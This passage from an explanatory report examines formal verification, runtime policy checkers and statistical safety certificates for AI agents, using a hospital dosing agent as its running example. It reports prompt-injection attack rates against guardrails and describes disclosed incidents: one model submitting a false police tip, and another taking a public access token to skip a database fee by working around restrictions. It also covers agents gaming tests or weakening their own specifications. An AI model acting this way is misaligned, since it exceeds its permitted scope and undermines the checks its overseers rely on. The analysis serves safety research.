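*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) carries out its proofs before the agent starts work. A language model turns a written policy into a Python function that allows or denies actions, and writes conditions the function must satisfy. The model also asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions, in the same P {Q} R form as the hospital's dose program. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and rewrites the code.

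While the agent is working, the system only has to run the finished function. In VeriGuard, another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text. If that model misreads 3,000 mg as 300 mg, the function applies its rule correctly to the wrong number and approves the dose. The hospital can avoid this by taking the dose directly from the tool call, which is also what the pharmacy receives, but that doesn't work for an allergy mentioned only in a referral letter.

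Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks hidden in an agent's prompts, tool results and memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. The agent completed 63% of its tasks under attack with VeriGuard, compared with 42% without a defence, and this was about as many as when nobody attacked it. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent completed 85% of its tasks with VeriGuard and 89% without it, although half of the attacks succeeded without it.

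It is doubtful whether the proofs contributed to these results. A language model that judged whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, although agents completed fewer tasks with it. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Proofs could still help with inputs outside the benchmark, but this test can't measure that.

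In a test closer to the hospital agent, VeriGuard correctly made every decision about which staff could see which intensive-care records, with each of three models. A set of hard-coded rules got 81% of the decisions right.

How the system responds to a violation made a large difference to how much work the agent got done:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
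| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

This suggests that the hospital's checker should block an overdose and tell the model that the limit for this child is 300 mg. If the checker only explained the limit, the model could still exceed it.

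### A proof for each action

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms. An AI system called Aristotle would translate a firm's policies into the proof language Lean. Each trade an agent proposed would become a theorem, for example that the trade's value is at most 10% of the firm's available capital. The trade would go ahead only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted a proof of the theorem. The system would also block a permissible trade if it failed to find a proof.

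For the hospital's order, the theorem would be 300 ≤ 15 × 20. The three-line program already calculates this, so proving it adds little. Separate proofs might be worthwhile for a policy with many interacting conditions, or for an auditor who wants to recheck each decision later.

Rashie reports no experiment with the protocol. The plan starts with a trial in which the system only records its decisions, so that the firm can compare them with those of its compliance staff. The claimed speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from a different system, Amazon Web Services' Cedar, which evaluates access requests rather than proving theorems about trades. Rashie says that the finished system would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", but the firm could still violate regulations if Aristotle mistranslated a policy.

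Rashie also argues that US financial regulation requires this kind of certainty. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders above preset limits on capital and size, and Rashie believes a filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden trades would not comply. But the passage Rashie quotes from the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, and a fixed limit in well-tested ordinary code seems to meet that standard. The rule is a good reason to put a hard limit outside the language model, but not a good reason to require proof that the limit is correct.

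Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what to which resource, is already in commercial use. According to Rashie, Amazon's engineers used Lean to prove, among other things, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tether* that Cedar pairs its Lean specification with a faster program that makes the decisions, and that engineers compare the two on test inputs. The proof therefore covers the specification, and the evidence that the program matches it comes from testing. Sistla and colleagues also describe Cedar as stateless, meaning that it judges each request without remembering earlier ones. It could enforce the dose limit, but for the allergy rule it would need other software to supply the agent's history.

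### Agents that can run their own code

All these checkers work best when a tool's name and arguments show what the tool will do. If the hospital agent can also run programs, it could write a script that sends an order straight to the pharmacy's server, and the first condition of the guarantee would fail.

Sistla and colleagues built Tether for such agents. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records what the command does and holds back outgoing network requests. The changes become permanent only if the policy permits everything the command did.

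Tether also tracks where sensitive data go. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, because the script may not have copied anything.

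On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. If a similar checker wrongly stopped 5% of the hospital's 100,000 yearly orders, a pharmacist would have to review about 14 extra orders a day. Tether's scope excludes activity it can't follow in detail, such as database queries, though it can block these entirely. This is a serious limit for a hospital agent, which works mostly through a database. The scope also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues say no formal guardrail can prevent those without making the agent less useful.

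Tether's proofs concern its policy language. They show, for example, that a denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. Users still have to trust the operating system, the network proxy and the software that infers what a command did.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the record of a run contains as on what the rules can express. If the hospital's log shows a weight of 20 kg but not whether it came from a ward scale or a referral letter, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that weights must be measured. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can trace the origin of data through many steps, including from one agent to another.

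### What can still go wrong at the hospital

If all three conditions hold, no order above the limit reaches the pharmacy. The patient may still come to harm.

The agent might confuse bed 12 with bed 21, where the patient is a 60 kg adult with a limit of 900 mg. The checker would then allow the 300 mg order. Another rule could require the order to name the patient whose chart the doctor has open. This would catch the agent's mistake, but not the mistake of a doctor who had opened the wrong chart.

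The agent might also fail to order the antibiotic. The checker evaluates only proposed actions, so it would have nothing to block. An "after" rule could raise an alarm if a run ended without the order the doctor had asked for, but someone would still have to place the order. A wrongly blocked order also leaves the patient without the antibiotic unless somebody follows it up.

The checker also fails if someone confuses pounds with kilograms. With 44 kg on file, it allows the 20 kg child up to 660 mg. The hospital could send an order to a pharmacist whenever the recorded weight is unusual for the child's age or differs from the previous weight by more than 20%. That would catch a recorded weight of 44 kg but probably miss one of 23 kg, which allows 345 mg.

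An order can be correct in every recorded detail and still be unnecessary. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where an agent can follow every rule and still edit code before establishing that the code needs changing. It proposes checking whether the agent has gathered enough evidence for the edit. The hospital could similarly require a lab result before certain antibiotics are ordered. The checker could easily confirm that the result exists, but deciding whether it justifies the drug requires medical judgement.

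### Are three layers necessary?

Adding more rules won't solve all these problems, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet when the checker runs. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the physical execution. A check on the plan can use only the request, the user's role and the policies, while a check during execution can also monitor the path of a robot's arm.

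The proof compares two runs with the same plan but different surroundings. A checker given only the plan must return the same result for both, even if one is safe and the other isn't. The same reasoning applies to two runs with the same surroundings but different movements. This part of the argument is sound, however sophisticated the checker is. For example, a check made when a drug is ordered can't catch kidney failure that begins overnight, but a check made when the nurse gives the drug might.

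Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that an adequate design needs at least three independently certified stages. This claim is hard to test because they count a single program that checks the request, the surroundings and the movement in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no single checker could be a counterexample. Their claim is then mainly a requirement to check each fact once it is available, along with a sensible demand that outsiders be able to inspect each stage separately.

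The number three is also less general than Bensalem and colleagues suggest. A checker with access to the current state of the records can also have access to the doctor's request, so it can settle both questions at once, just before an order goes out. They object that an unauthorised plan might already have begun by then. That is a real danger with a robot that has to drive down a corridor to find out whether a room is closed. The hospital agent can usually read a record without changing anything, so the check can wait, provided the agent has permission to read the record. Some permissions also depend on the circumstances. For instance, a doctor may be allowed to open a stranger's record only in an emergency.

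The third layer isn't always needed either. A tablet order is a single database entry with no movement to monitor, so it needs one check when the agent places the order and another when the nurse gives the tablet. An infusion pump that delivers an opioid for eight hours also needs monitoring while it runs, because the patient's breathing may slow. The number of checks should depend on when the relevant facts can change.

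Existing tools can belong to more than one layer. Bensalem and colleagues treat AgentSpec, Agent-C and VeriGuard as checks on intent and policy, but Agent-C also reads the current database before each call, and one of AgentSpec's driving rules increases the car's following distance when the vehicle ahead comes within 10 metres. Hand-written rules of this kind prevented violations in all eight of AgentSpec's driving scenarios. One rule language can evidently work at several stages. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also proposes covering several stages for robots, with checks before an action, monitoring during it, and ways to undo it or let a person take over.

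Bensalem and colleagues do not determine how much their design would hinder an agent's work. They restrict it to agents that plan slowly enough for the checks to keep up, and they acknowledge that a layer could satisfy its safety requirement by blocking every action. If each of three checks at the hospital wrongly stopped 2% of good orders, together they could stop up to 6%, or 6,000 a year, including some for medicine that patients need urgently.

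## Whether the rules and the model of the world are right

Every formal guarantee is about whether a system follows a written rule, and many also rely on a description of the system's surroundings. If the rule or the description is wrong, a patient can get the wrong dose even though the proof is valid. For instance, an action checker enforces whatever limit is in its dose table, even if that limit is wrong.

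### A rule translated wrongly

Hospitals write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formulas. Autoformalisation is the use of a machine to do this. Suppose the policy limits an antibiotic to 15 mg per kilogram and the machine writes micrograms instead of milligrams. The limit for a 20 kg child falls from 300 mg to 0.3 mg. The checker then blocks every useful order, and a pharmacist will probably find the mistake the same day.

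Suppose the policy limits a strong opioid to 2 micrograms per kilogram, and the machine makes the opposite mistake, raising the child's limit from 40 micrograms to 40 mg. The checker still approves ordinary orders, so nobody notices a problem until the agent proposes an overdose. People tend to notice quickly when a mistake makes a rule too strict, but a mistake that makes it too lax can stay hidden for years. If the hospital corrects only the mistakes it notices, most of those that remain will be dangerous.

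Proving the code correct may not catch such a mistake. In VeriGuard, a language model writes both the policy code and the conditions that the code must satisfy. If it misreads the unit in both, the proof will succeed.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Bayless and colleagues at Amazon tested a system that translates policies into logic and then judges whether statements are valid under them. When accuracy matters most, it translates a statement several times and compares the results. They report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely called an invalid statement valid. This figure doesn't directly measure the share of policy rules that a machine translates correctly. But even with a 1% error rate per rule, a hospital with 400 rules could expect about four wrong ones, and if errors were independent, the chance of having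 none would be only about 2%.

Repeated translation catches random errors but not ambiguities that the machine resolves the same way every time. If the machine always translates a policy's "four doses a day" as four per calendar day, the checker will allow four doses just before midnight and four more just after.

A pharmacist who can't read logic can still check what a formula implies. For example, a solver can calculate the largest opioid dose that the rules allow for a 20 kg child, and if the answer is 40 mg, any pharmacist would see that it is wrong. The hospital can also test the rules on orders that its staff already know to be safe or dangerous. Both methods work well, but only for the drugs and situations that somebody thinks to check.

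### A rule nobody wrote

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes such cases as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions but, in Anthropic's words, "did not rule out form submissions".

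One of the pages was about a murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September.

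The instructions amount to a simple specification. For every action *a* in the run:

*a* is not in {log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy, submit something destructive}

The tip arguably satisfies this formula, so even a correct checker could have let it through. Someone might call a false murder tip destructive, but a program can't easily tell that from the text in a form.

A list of forbidden actions permits anything its writer forgot, while a list of permitted actions blocks it. Listing permitted actions is usually safer, but it can make an agent much less useful. For example, if the list leaves out form submissions, the agent can't use most search boxes, because a search box is also a form. The developer could instead allow only GET requests, which are meant for fetching information, and block POST requests, which usually send data to be stored or acted on. This would probably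 stop most tip forms and allow most searches, but not every website follows the convention.

Other cases that Anthropic disclosed show how an agent can get around a prohibition. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A rule against logging in or making purchases might not have covered this, since the model arguably did neither. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The more persistent an agent is, the more likely it is to find a route that the rule's author didn't consider. The police tip is an exception, because Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

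*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about scope might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that its models are given ambiguous tasks every day. Brinsa, a consultant, argues that a certificate should cover a specific combination of model, permitted actions and controls, so that giving an agent a new permission reopens the approval. This rule would also be sensible for the hospital, where an agent that can only read records and place orders can't send a tip to the police.

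Rules can be missing even when the agent has only a short list of tools. Two products with different names may both contain paracetamol. If the dose table lists them as separate drugs, the agent can order the maximum of each and give the patient twice the safe amount, without breaking the dose rule for either.

Zietsman points out that nobody has to check an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer writes, for the kind of gaps that aviation standards count as defects. He cites a companion study in which 37% of documents governing AI fell below a threshold for structural quality. The threshold comes from his own framework, whose criteria include whether a document defines success and limits its scope, so the figure is only a rough guide. A document could also pass every structural check without mentioning police tip forms.

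### A world that differs from the model

Suppose the hospital's infusion pump is set for a drug concentration of 50 mg per millilitre, so it delivers 6 ml for a 300 mg order. If a new supplier's vials contain 100 mg per millilitre, the same 6 ml contains 600 mg. The child gets a double dose even though the rule, the checker and the recorded weight are all correct.

A system can also change its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then become more aggressive around them. At the hospital, nurses who trust the checker may stop recalculating doses themselves. A model based on how carefully they worked before the agent arrived would then be too optimistic.

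Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools used in certification, a tool approved for one operating environment doesn't automatically keep its approval in another. The applicant has to show that the two environments are equivalent. The hospital could treat its assumptions the same way, so that a change of supplier would suspend the guarantee until someone had checked the new vials.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how much a faulty model weakens a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a property is proved for *n* steps of the model, it holds in the real world with probability at least:

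(1 − ε)ⁿ

PhysicianBench tasks took 27 tool calls on average. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for a 27-step run holds with probability at least 97.3%. To keep the chance of failure below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need a model that is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 270,000 steps. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 810,000 steps without an error, or 30,000 runs, which is as many as the hospital would need to test the agent directly.

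Testing is therefore still necessary even with the proof, but the hospital can test the model of the world on its ordinary records, without running the agent. The test results also remain useful when the supplier replaces the language model, as long as the new one doesn't change how staff behave.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for dealing with these problems is Dalrymple and colleagues' "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

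The main difference from an ordinary action checker is that the specification can refer to outcomes. The hospital's dose rule only compares an order with a limit. Under guaranteed safe AI, the rule could be that the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood stays below a toxic level. Nobody knows exactly how an individual patient's body will respond, so the hospital would use a set *W* of possible models and require, for every model *w* in *W*:

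P_w(the patient reaches a toxic level) ≤ p

Here p is the risk the hospital accepts. Each model can include chance, and the set of models covers uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

A simple model estimates the peak concentration as dose ÷ (V × weight), where V measures how widely the drug spreads through the body. Suppose V is between 0.2 and 0.4 litres per kilogram and the toxic level is 80 mg per litre. For the 20 kg child, a 300 mg dose gives a peak between 37.5 and 75 mg per litre, so the order is safe for every V in the range. If the agent orders another 300 mg while up to half of the first dose is still in the blood, the peak could reach 112.5 mg per litre. The verifier could not prove the second order safe, although a rule that limits only single doses would allow it.

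A gatekeeper applies this test before the AI acts and allows only actions that the verifier has proved acceptable. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes building one largely with AI. Some models would help experts write the world model and specification, and others would search for proofs. Another process would adapt a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. People would audit the mathematical models, and a formally verified program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

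Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | What this could mean at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | The language model decides alone |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network predicts each patient's response |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Learned models of drug effects, compared with published ones |
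| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Pharmacologists check every equation |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | A model of the body derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | A rule about the program's output alone |

The concentration model would be at Level 3 if pharmacologists had audited it. The theorem about the three-line dose program is close to Level 5 because it doesn't cover how drugs affect patients. Level 5 provides the most certainty, but only for rules that don't depend on how the world works, which excludes most of what the hospital cares about.

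Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar scale for specifications, from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete description of everything people want. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They suggest substituting something easier to define, as the hospital does in using a blood concentration to stand for poisoning.

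Dalrymple and colleagues would also count a system as "guaranteed safe" without proof that it never causes harm. They accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm or, without a proved limit, an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer does more work.

They support their case with the history of bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood them better. This is a good argument for understanding a system instead of relying on trial and error, but a weaker one for formal verification, since bridge engineers also rely on tested materials and generous safety margins.

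### The world may be too complex to model

Some critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where knowledge is poor. This works when the uncertainty has known limits. If a badly dehydrated child has a V of 0.15, which is outside the range in the hospital's model, a 300 mg dose produces 100 mg per litre and the guarantee doesn't apply.

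They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so the hospital can check a stated range for V when it couldn't check an assumption implicit in a network's weights.

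Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of plans for provably safe AI in 2024, and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, answered it. Dickson pointed out that few engineers use formal methods. Omohundro agreed that this was some evidence of serious obstacles, but thought that more dangerous AI would increase the need for proof and that AI would make proofs easier to produce. He rejected the common objection that no algorithm can verify every program, arguing that engineers can design programs to be verifiable. Experience at Darlington supports him on this point, since engineers there found verification much easier to manage when they planned for it from the start.

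Dickson also objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro answered that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and electronics. Others in the discussion disputed how much this helps, because engineers usually choose their approximations for a particular problem and correct them with measurements, and nobody has worked out in detail how water freezes from particle physics alone. One defender replied that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out, so the series of approximations from particles to materials is sound even where nobody can compute all of it.

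The critics have the better argument in the hospital case. Nobody can tell from the laws of physics whether a particular child is allergic to penicillin. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. Researchers have to learn those facts from observation.

Another critic asked how anyone could prove that a program won't cause damage somewhere else. It might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a distant database server. Ruling this out would require a model of every system the program could contact. The police tip raises the same difficulty. Sending text through a form is usually harmless, but it mattered here because the form belonged to a murder investigation.

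Omohundro's aim avoids part of this problem. When asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, he said he wanted to protect infrastructure from attack. Engineers would have to prove that a database server withstands a defined class of attacks, but not that every visitor is harmless. An untrusted AI could design the server, as long as it supplied a proof that a trusted program could check.

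This is much more realistic, but it protects only what people have verified. A critic suggested that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro conceded that the problem could be huge, and said the future he had in mind would require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. His reply therefore depends on political agreement as well as better mathematics. He also agreed that the transition could bring great hardship and loss of life.

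### ARIA's test

The main public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it in 2024 around the gatekeeper. He wanted to show that AI could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing the electricity grid or planning clinical trials, while meeting quantitative safety guarantees.

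The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a common objection. Mathematicians and software developers would build a language for models and specifications, to show that people can define real-world safety. A machine-learning team would train a controller with verifiable safety bounds, to show that such a system could compete with ordinary AI. Applied projects would then lead to a system in use, to show that organisations would adopt it.

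Dalrymple also hoped to influence governments and AI companies. He argued that countries might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if guarantees seemed achievable within 15 years and the restricted systems could deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped its search for a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA decided to expand the mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid or other critical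 infrastructure.

The agency later cancelled its planned second call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA gives another reason on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*: the original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says proved false. Demonstrating a safer way to release such AI has less influence once companies are already releasing it another way. ARIA let projects from the first round finish, including one on drug supply chains.

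Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, originally aimed to keep powerful AI behind a verified gatekeeper. It now aims mainly to use AI to build verified software, and its new goals are close to Omohundro's. Ammann hopes to extend the work to medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve.

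These changes leave open whether the gatekeeper is possible. ARIA cancelled the main experiment before anyone could run it, and neither of Ammann's reasons is that researchers failed to write a good world model. But the objection that safety in the real world is too hard to specify remains largely unanswered. Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because engineers can describe software exactly and attackers can test the result quickly. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter. Those results are good evidence for verified software, but they don't show that researchers could verify a model of a patient.

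### What cheaper proofs change

Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI's progress in proving theorems would transform safety work, and AI has since made that progress. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project by Axiom Math for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a machine-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

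In both projects, the agents were putting an existing human proof into a form a computer could check. Proving software correct is somewhat different, because usually nobody has written a proof yet. But many software proofs are long and tedious and need no deep new idea, so they should suit AI well. If agents could do in weeks the kind of work that took 35 person-years at Darlington, many companies could afford to verify code they now only test.

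Fast automated proofs would also make software easier to change. The regulator froze Darlington's original software, but with these proofs the hospital could change its dose program in the morning and prove it correct again by the afternoon.

Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be useful in training AI. An AI can sometimes pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, but a proof checker is much harder to fool because the proof has to cover every case. This holds only if the AI can't change what it has to prove. If the same agent writes the program and its specification, it could choose a weak rule, such as "the dose is never negative", and prove that the program follows it without showing that the dose is safe.

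Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't have this problem. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant centuries before anyone proved it, and a reader can check in a minute that the formal version matches. The classification takes longer to check because its statement depends on many definitions, but mathematicians had agreed on those too. The hospital has no agreed statement of safe prescribing. A computer can check a proof against a formula, but it can't check the formula against what the hospital wants, because no complete formal description of that exists.

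Suppose writing and agreeing the hospital's rules costs £50,000, and proving the software correct costs £200,000. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to £2,000, the total falls from £250,000 to £52,000, and the rules account for 96% of it instead of 20%. Ammann expects a similar shift in trust. As proofs become easier, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully.

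AI can also help with that work by searching for orders that satisfy every rule but look dangerous, such as the double dose of paracetamol, and showing them to a pharmacist. It can point out rules that contradict each other, too. If proofs took less effort to write, checks of the specification like those on the SHOLIS helicopter project would become routine. This would help less with verifying the language model itself, because verifying a large network is hard for reasons other than the effort of writing proofs.

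Some questions about the rules have no technical answer. A dying patient in severe pain may need more of an opioid than the usual limit allows. If the hospital makes no exception, the checker may block the dose and leave the patient in pain. If the hospital lets the agent exceed the limit for patients marked as dying, a wrong entry in the record could lead to a fatal overdose. An AI can work out what each rule would permit, and perhaps estimate how often each would cause harm, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable to relieve pain. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such criteria by deliberating together. Ammann's programme is still looking for ways to do that when the people affected disagree.

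## Statistical certificates and safety cases

A proof can't determine how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has yet produced a safety proof for a large language model. A regulator who still has to decide can ask for a statistical certificate or a safety case. A statistical certificate is an upper bound on a failure rate, calculated from samples and stated with a confidence level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence can include both certificates and proofs.

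### Levy and Perl's certificate

In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and ε, the range of variation (such as sensor noise or differences in wording) within which the system must keep giving the right answer. The system passes if an upper bound on its failure probability, calculated from samples, is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects an accident rate that society tolerates and doesn't guarantee that every driver who obeys it is safe.

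The calculation uses two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one input at a time. Suppose the hospital has a small classifier that reads a note and gives its confidence in "allergy" and "no allergy". For one note that records an allergy, the developer would:

1. Make 1,000 random variations of the note, all within ε.
2. Run each through the classifier and record its highest confidence in a wrong answer.
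3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, try to rescale them so that they do.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.

If the wrong answer's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it needs 0.50 to win, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. A normally distributed score reaches that threshold about once in a billion samples. A thousand samples therefore seem to support a bound that would otherwise take billions of trials to establish.

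Using fewer samples works only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond them. Suppose one variation in 100,000 deletes the word "allergic" and raises the wrong answer's score to 0.90. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, and the scores may look normal, but the true failure rate is 10,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

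The second tool, gRoMA, covers a whole category of inputs. It draws inputs at random, applies RoMA to each one the network classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. It skips inputs the network gets wrong, so the hospital would have to count those mistakes separately. Neither tool needs the network's weights, but both need its confidence scores, which a company selling access to a language model may not provide. One advantage over proof is that the developer can simply repeat the sampling after an update, using the same δ and ε.

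*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, a formal method that keeps dividing the input space until it can calculate the exact failure probability. Exact Count works only on small networks, such as the 300-unit ones used for collision avoidance. On those networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers. Exact Count took hours, and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks, while RoMA took about 8 minutes. This is good evidence that RoMA measures moderate probabilities accurately, but it provides little evidence about failure rates as low as one in a billion, which are far smaller than the possible error.

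The normality assumption often fails for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores frequently failed the normality test even after rescaling. The robustness estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. But the second estimate is 0.1 percentage points too optimistic, which is ten times the total failure rate allowed under a limit of 1 in 10,000. Levy and Perl accept that without normality there is no formal certificate. They suggest redefining ε to cover variations that produce normal scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. A certificate based on that definition wouldn't cover the typing errors in the hospital's notes.

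Levy and Perl's case study is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among these conditions according to how often each occurs. The developer would then sample pedestrian images, vary them and calculate the bound. Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept and report no measurements from an actual braking system. They note that the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give that size.

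### What Hoeffding's bound costs

The margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, apply to agents. For n independent trials and a confidence of 1 − α:

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

To get a margin of t, the developer needs n = ln(2/α) / (2t²) trials. At 95% confidence, ln(2/α) is about 3.69, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400 trials. A margin of 0.0001 requires about 184 million, or more than 1,800 years of the hospital's orders. Making the margin 100 times smaller always requires 10,000 times as many trials.

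The braking system would need a margin of one in a billion. Reaching that margin at the 99% confidence that Levy and Perl mention would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer checking a million images a second would take 84,000 years, and gRoMA requires many variations of each image. The developer would also have to convert a failure rate per image into one per hour.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare, because it has to hold for any system, including one that fails half the time, whose results vary a great deal. A system that almost never fails gives much steadier results. The 3/p rule uses this fact, so 30,000 faultless runs are enough for a bound of 1 in 10,000. The empirical Bernstein bound instead adjusts the margin to the variation in the sample. If there are no failures, the margin is 3 ln(3/α)/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes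 about 123,000 trials.

Zhang and Kang tested these bounds on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,200 programming problems. They counted 14.2% of its programs as unsafe, including any that failed to compile, and reported a Hoeffding bound of 17.1%. Their formula gives 18.1% for 1,200 problems, so the published bound is either wrong or based on more samples. They also reported a "conformal" bound of 15.4%, calculated as the 95th percentile of the risk scores. But if every program scores 0 or 1 and 14% score 1, that percentile is 1, or 100%. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that these certificates work for agents.

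### Conformal risk control

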